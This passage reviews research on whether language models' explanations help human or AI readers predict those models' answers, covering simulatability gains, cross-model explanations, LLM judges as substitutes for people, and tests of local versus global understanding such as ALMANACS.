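An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything particular to the model that wrote it, because it may contain facts about the subject or reasoning that most models would follow. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models.

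The difference was consistent across all five families, which is evidence that a model's explanations can contain information about it that outsiders can't infer from its answers. But about nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from another model, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the model describing its own reasons. That weakens the claim that the gain measures faithfulness, though it doesn't matter to a user who only wants better predictions.

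Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. Three small language models answered a question about a passage, and a judge, GPT-5 mini, predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage. Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
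|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential feature, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word in the passage | −1.1 to 0.6 |

*Ranges across the three models.*

Rewording a feature attribution in fluent prose helped much less than showing the sentence. Chain-of-thought explanations helped most, whereas in Hong and Roth's other study they were no better than post-hoc ones. This may be because step-by-step reasoning about a passage can contain the answer to the next question. In one example, the model's reasoning included the statement that the passage did not mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office had been founded. The judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

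Much of this benefit also remained when the judge used one model's explanations to predict another model. Llama 3's chain-of-thought explanations raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other two models.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives another reason to treat a gain in prediction (simulatability gain) as only a partial measure of faithfulness. The thesis distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (how understandable and convincing an explanation seems) and utility (whether it helps someone achieve a goal). In its experiments, training models to do better on one test of chain-of-thought faithfulness did not consistently improve their results on others. Training a model to increase its simulatability gain might likewise improve its explanations on this test without making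 them more faithful by other measures.

### When a language model stands in for the reader

Language models made most of the predictions in these studies. They are much cheaper than people and can read thousands of explanations, but their predictions are evidence about human understanding only if they interpret explanations as people do. Several of the studies checked this by using Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between models and people.

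| What the reader had to do | Agreement between people | Agreement between GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo and people |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the answer an explanation implies, yes/no questions | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Work out the answer an explanation implies, choice between two replies | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Check which units appear, news summaries | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Check which units appear, medical advice | 0.74 | 0.65 |

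The first two rows come from Chen and colleagues and the last two from Limpijankit and colleagues. In both studies, the language model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human annotator on these tasks, although people agreed only modestly on some of them. The tasks require the reader to judge what a text implies or contains, but not to learn how a model behaves.

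Judges matched people much less closely when the task was to predict a model's answer. The judge in Hong and Roth's study made the same yes/no prediction as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. If both predicted yes half of the time, that would be a kappa of only about 0.2. The judges also gained 15 to 30 points from the explanations, while people gained two, so the judges' results alone would have greatly overstated how much the explanations helped people.

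Language models can also predict a model's outputs without using the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this with text classifiers that were wrong on half of the test items. With no examples or explanations, language models matched the classifiers on more than 70% of items in several datasets, which required making at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. Two descriptions of what a classifier associated with dentists led to identical average scores, though one was about teeth and dentistry and the other about professors and scholarship.

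Researchers have tried to prevent this by replacing the labels with names such as "Class 1", but the best-scoring explanations then simply revealed that Class 1 meant "surgeon", which doesn't explain how the classifier decides. These experiments used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also solve more of the tasks without them.

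If a language model predicts better with an explanation, the explanation contains usable information. People may still be unable to find that information, remember it or apply it. Mayne and colleagues did not test this because all their predictors were language models. A lack of improvement is informative only if the researcher has shown that the predictor can use a good explanation.

### Around one case or across the range

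Most of these tests cover only cases similar to one explained case. Suppose a model uses twenty yes/no features. For any case, 20 others differ in one feature and 190 differ in two, so a test like that of Mayne and colleagues could cover 210 of about a million other cases. As with the refused applicant's rule, a reader could be right about the most similar cases and still have a false view of the model.

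Testing one explanation at a time also misses what readers learn by combining several. In the loan table, for example, only a reader who compares the explanations of cases 3 and 6 will notice that a co-signer can help one applicant and hurt another.

A test of global understanding would start with a stated range of inputs, such as all the loan applications a bank receives. People would read the model's explanations of many cases from across that range. They would then predict the model's answers to new cases without seeing explanations, including cases that differ in many ways from any they had seen. A comparison group would see the same original cases and answers without explanations, since people can learn a lot from examples alone. Another group could read explanations by a different model that had given the same answers, to test whether the first group had learned anything specific to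 the model being studied.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is the closest existing test. Each scenario had five blanks with 15 possible phrases for each, giving 15⁵ = 759,375 versions. The scenarios covered twelve subjects, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and harmful requests. The reader saw ten versions of a scenario with a small language model's answers and explanations, then predicted the probability that the model would answer yes to a new version. The new version came without an explanation and could contain phrases absent from the examples.

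They scored predictions by their KL divergence from the model's actual probabilities:

KL = y × ln(y/q) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y)/(1 − q)),

where y is the model's probability of answering yes and q is the reader's prediction. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting 50% when the true figure is 70% scores about 0.08.

With GPT-4 as the reader, the average score without explanations was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. When the models explained their own answers, it was 0.10 for both, so their explanations did not help. Three other kinds of explanation, such as lists of the most influential words, made almost no difference either. But GPT-4 could use good explanations. When Mills and colleagues gave it accurate descriptions of an artificial model, its error fell from 0.54 to 0.30 with a vague description and to 0.16 with the model's exact weights.

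Ten people, hired for 40 hours each, also made the same kind of prediction on five of the subjects. Overall, no kind of explanation clearly helped them either, although self-explanations helped with hiring decisions, where GPT-4 had shown no benefit. GPT-4 generally predicted the models better than the people did.

This test covered a wider range than the others, but each prediction still concerned the same scenario as the examples. Readers also got the ten most similar examples for each new question, so they never had to form a single picture of the model and apply it to every question. The two models were small even for 2023. In the later tests by Mayne and colleagues, the smallest Qwen 3 models gave the least helpful explanations in that family, so a more capable model might give explanations good enough to change the result.

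In two later studies, language models rather than people learned from many explanations. In the September 2026 experiments on text classifiers, the simulators studied explained examples and then classified new texts without explanations. Their gains were small. Hong and Roth's reading-comprehension study trained a small language model to imitate another model's answers, with or without adding that other model's explanations to the training material. Only chain-of-thought explanations consistently improved the imitation. Training adjusts a network's parameters over many examples, so this result can't show how much a person would learn from reading the same explanations.
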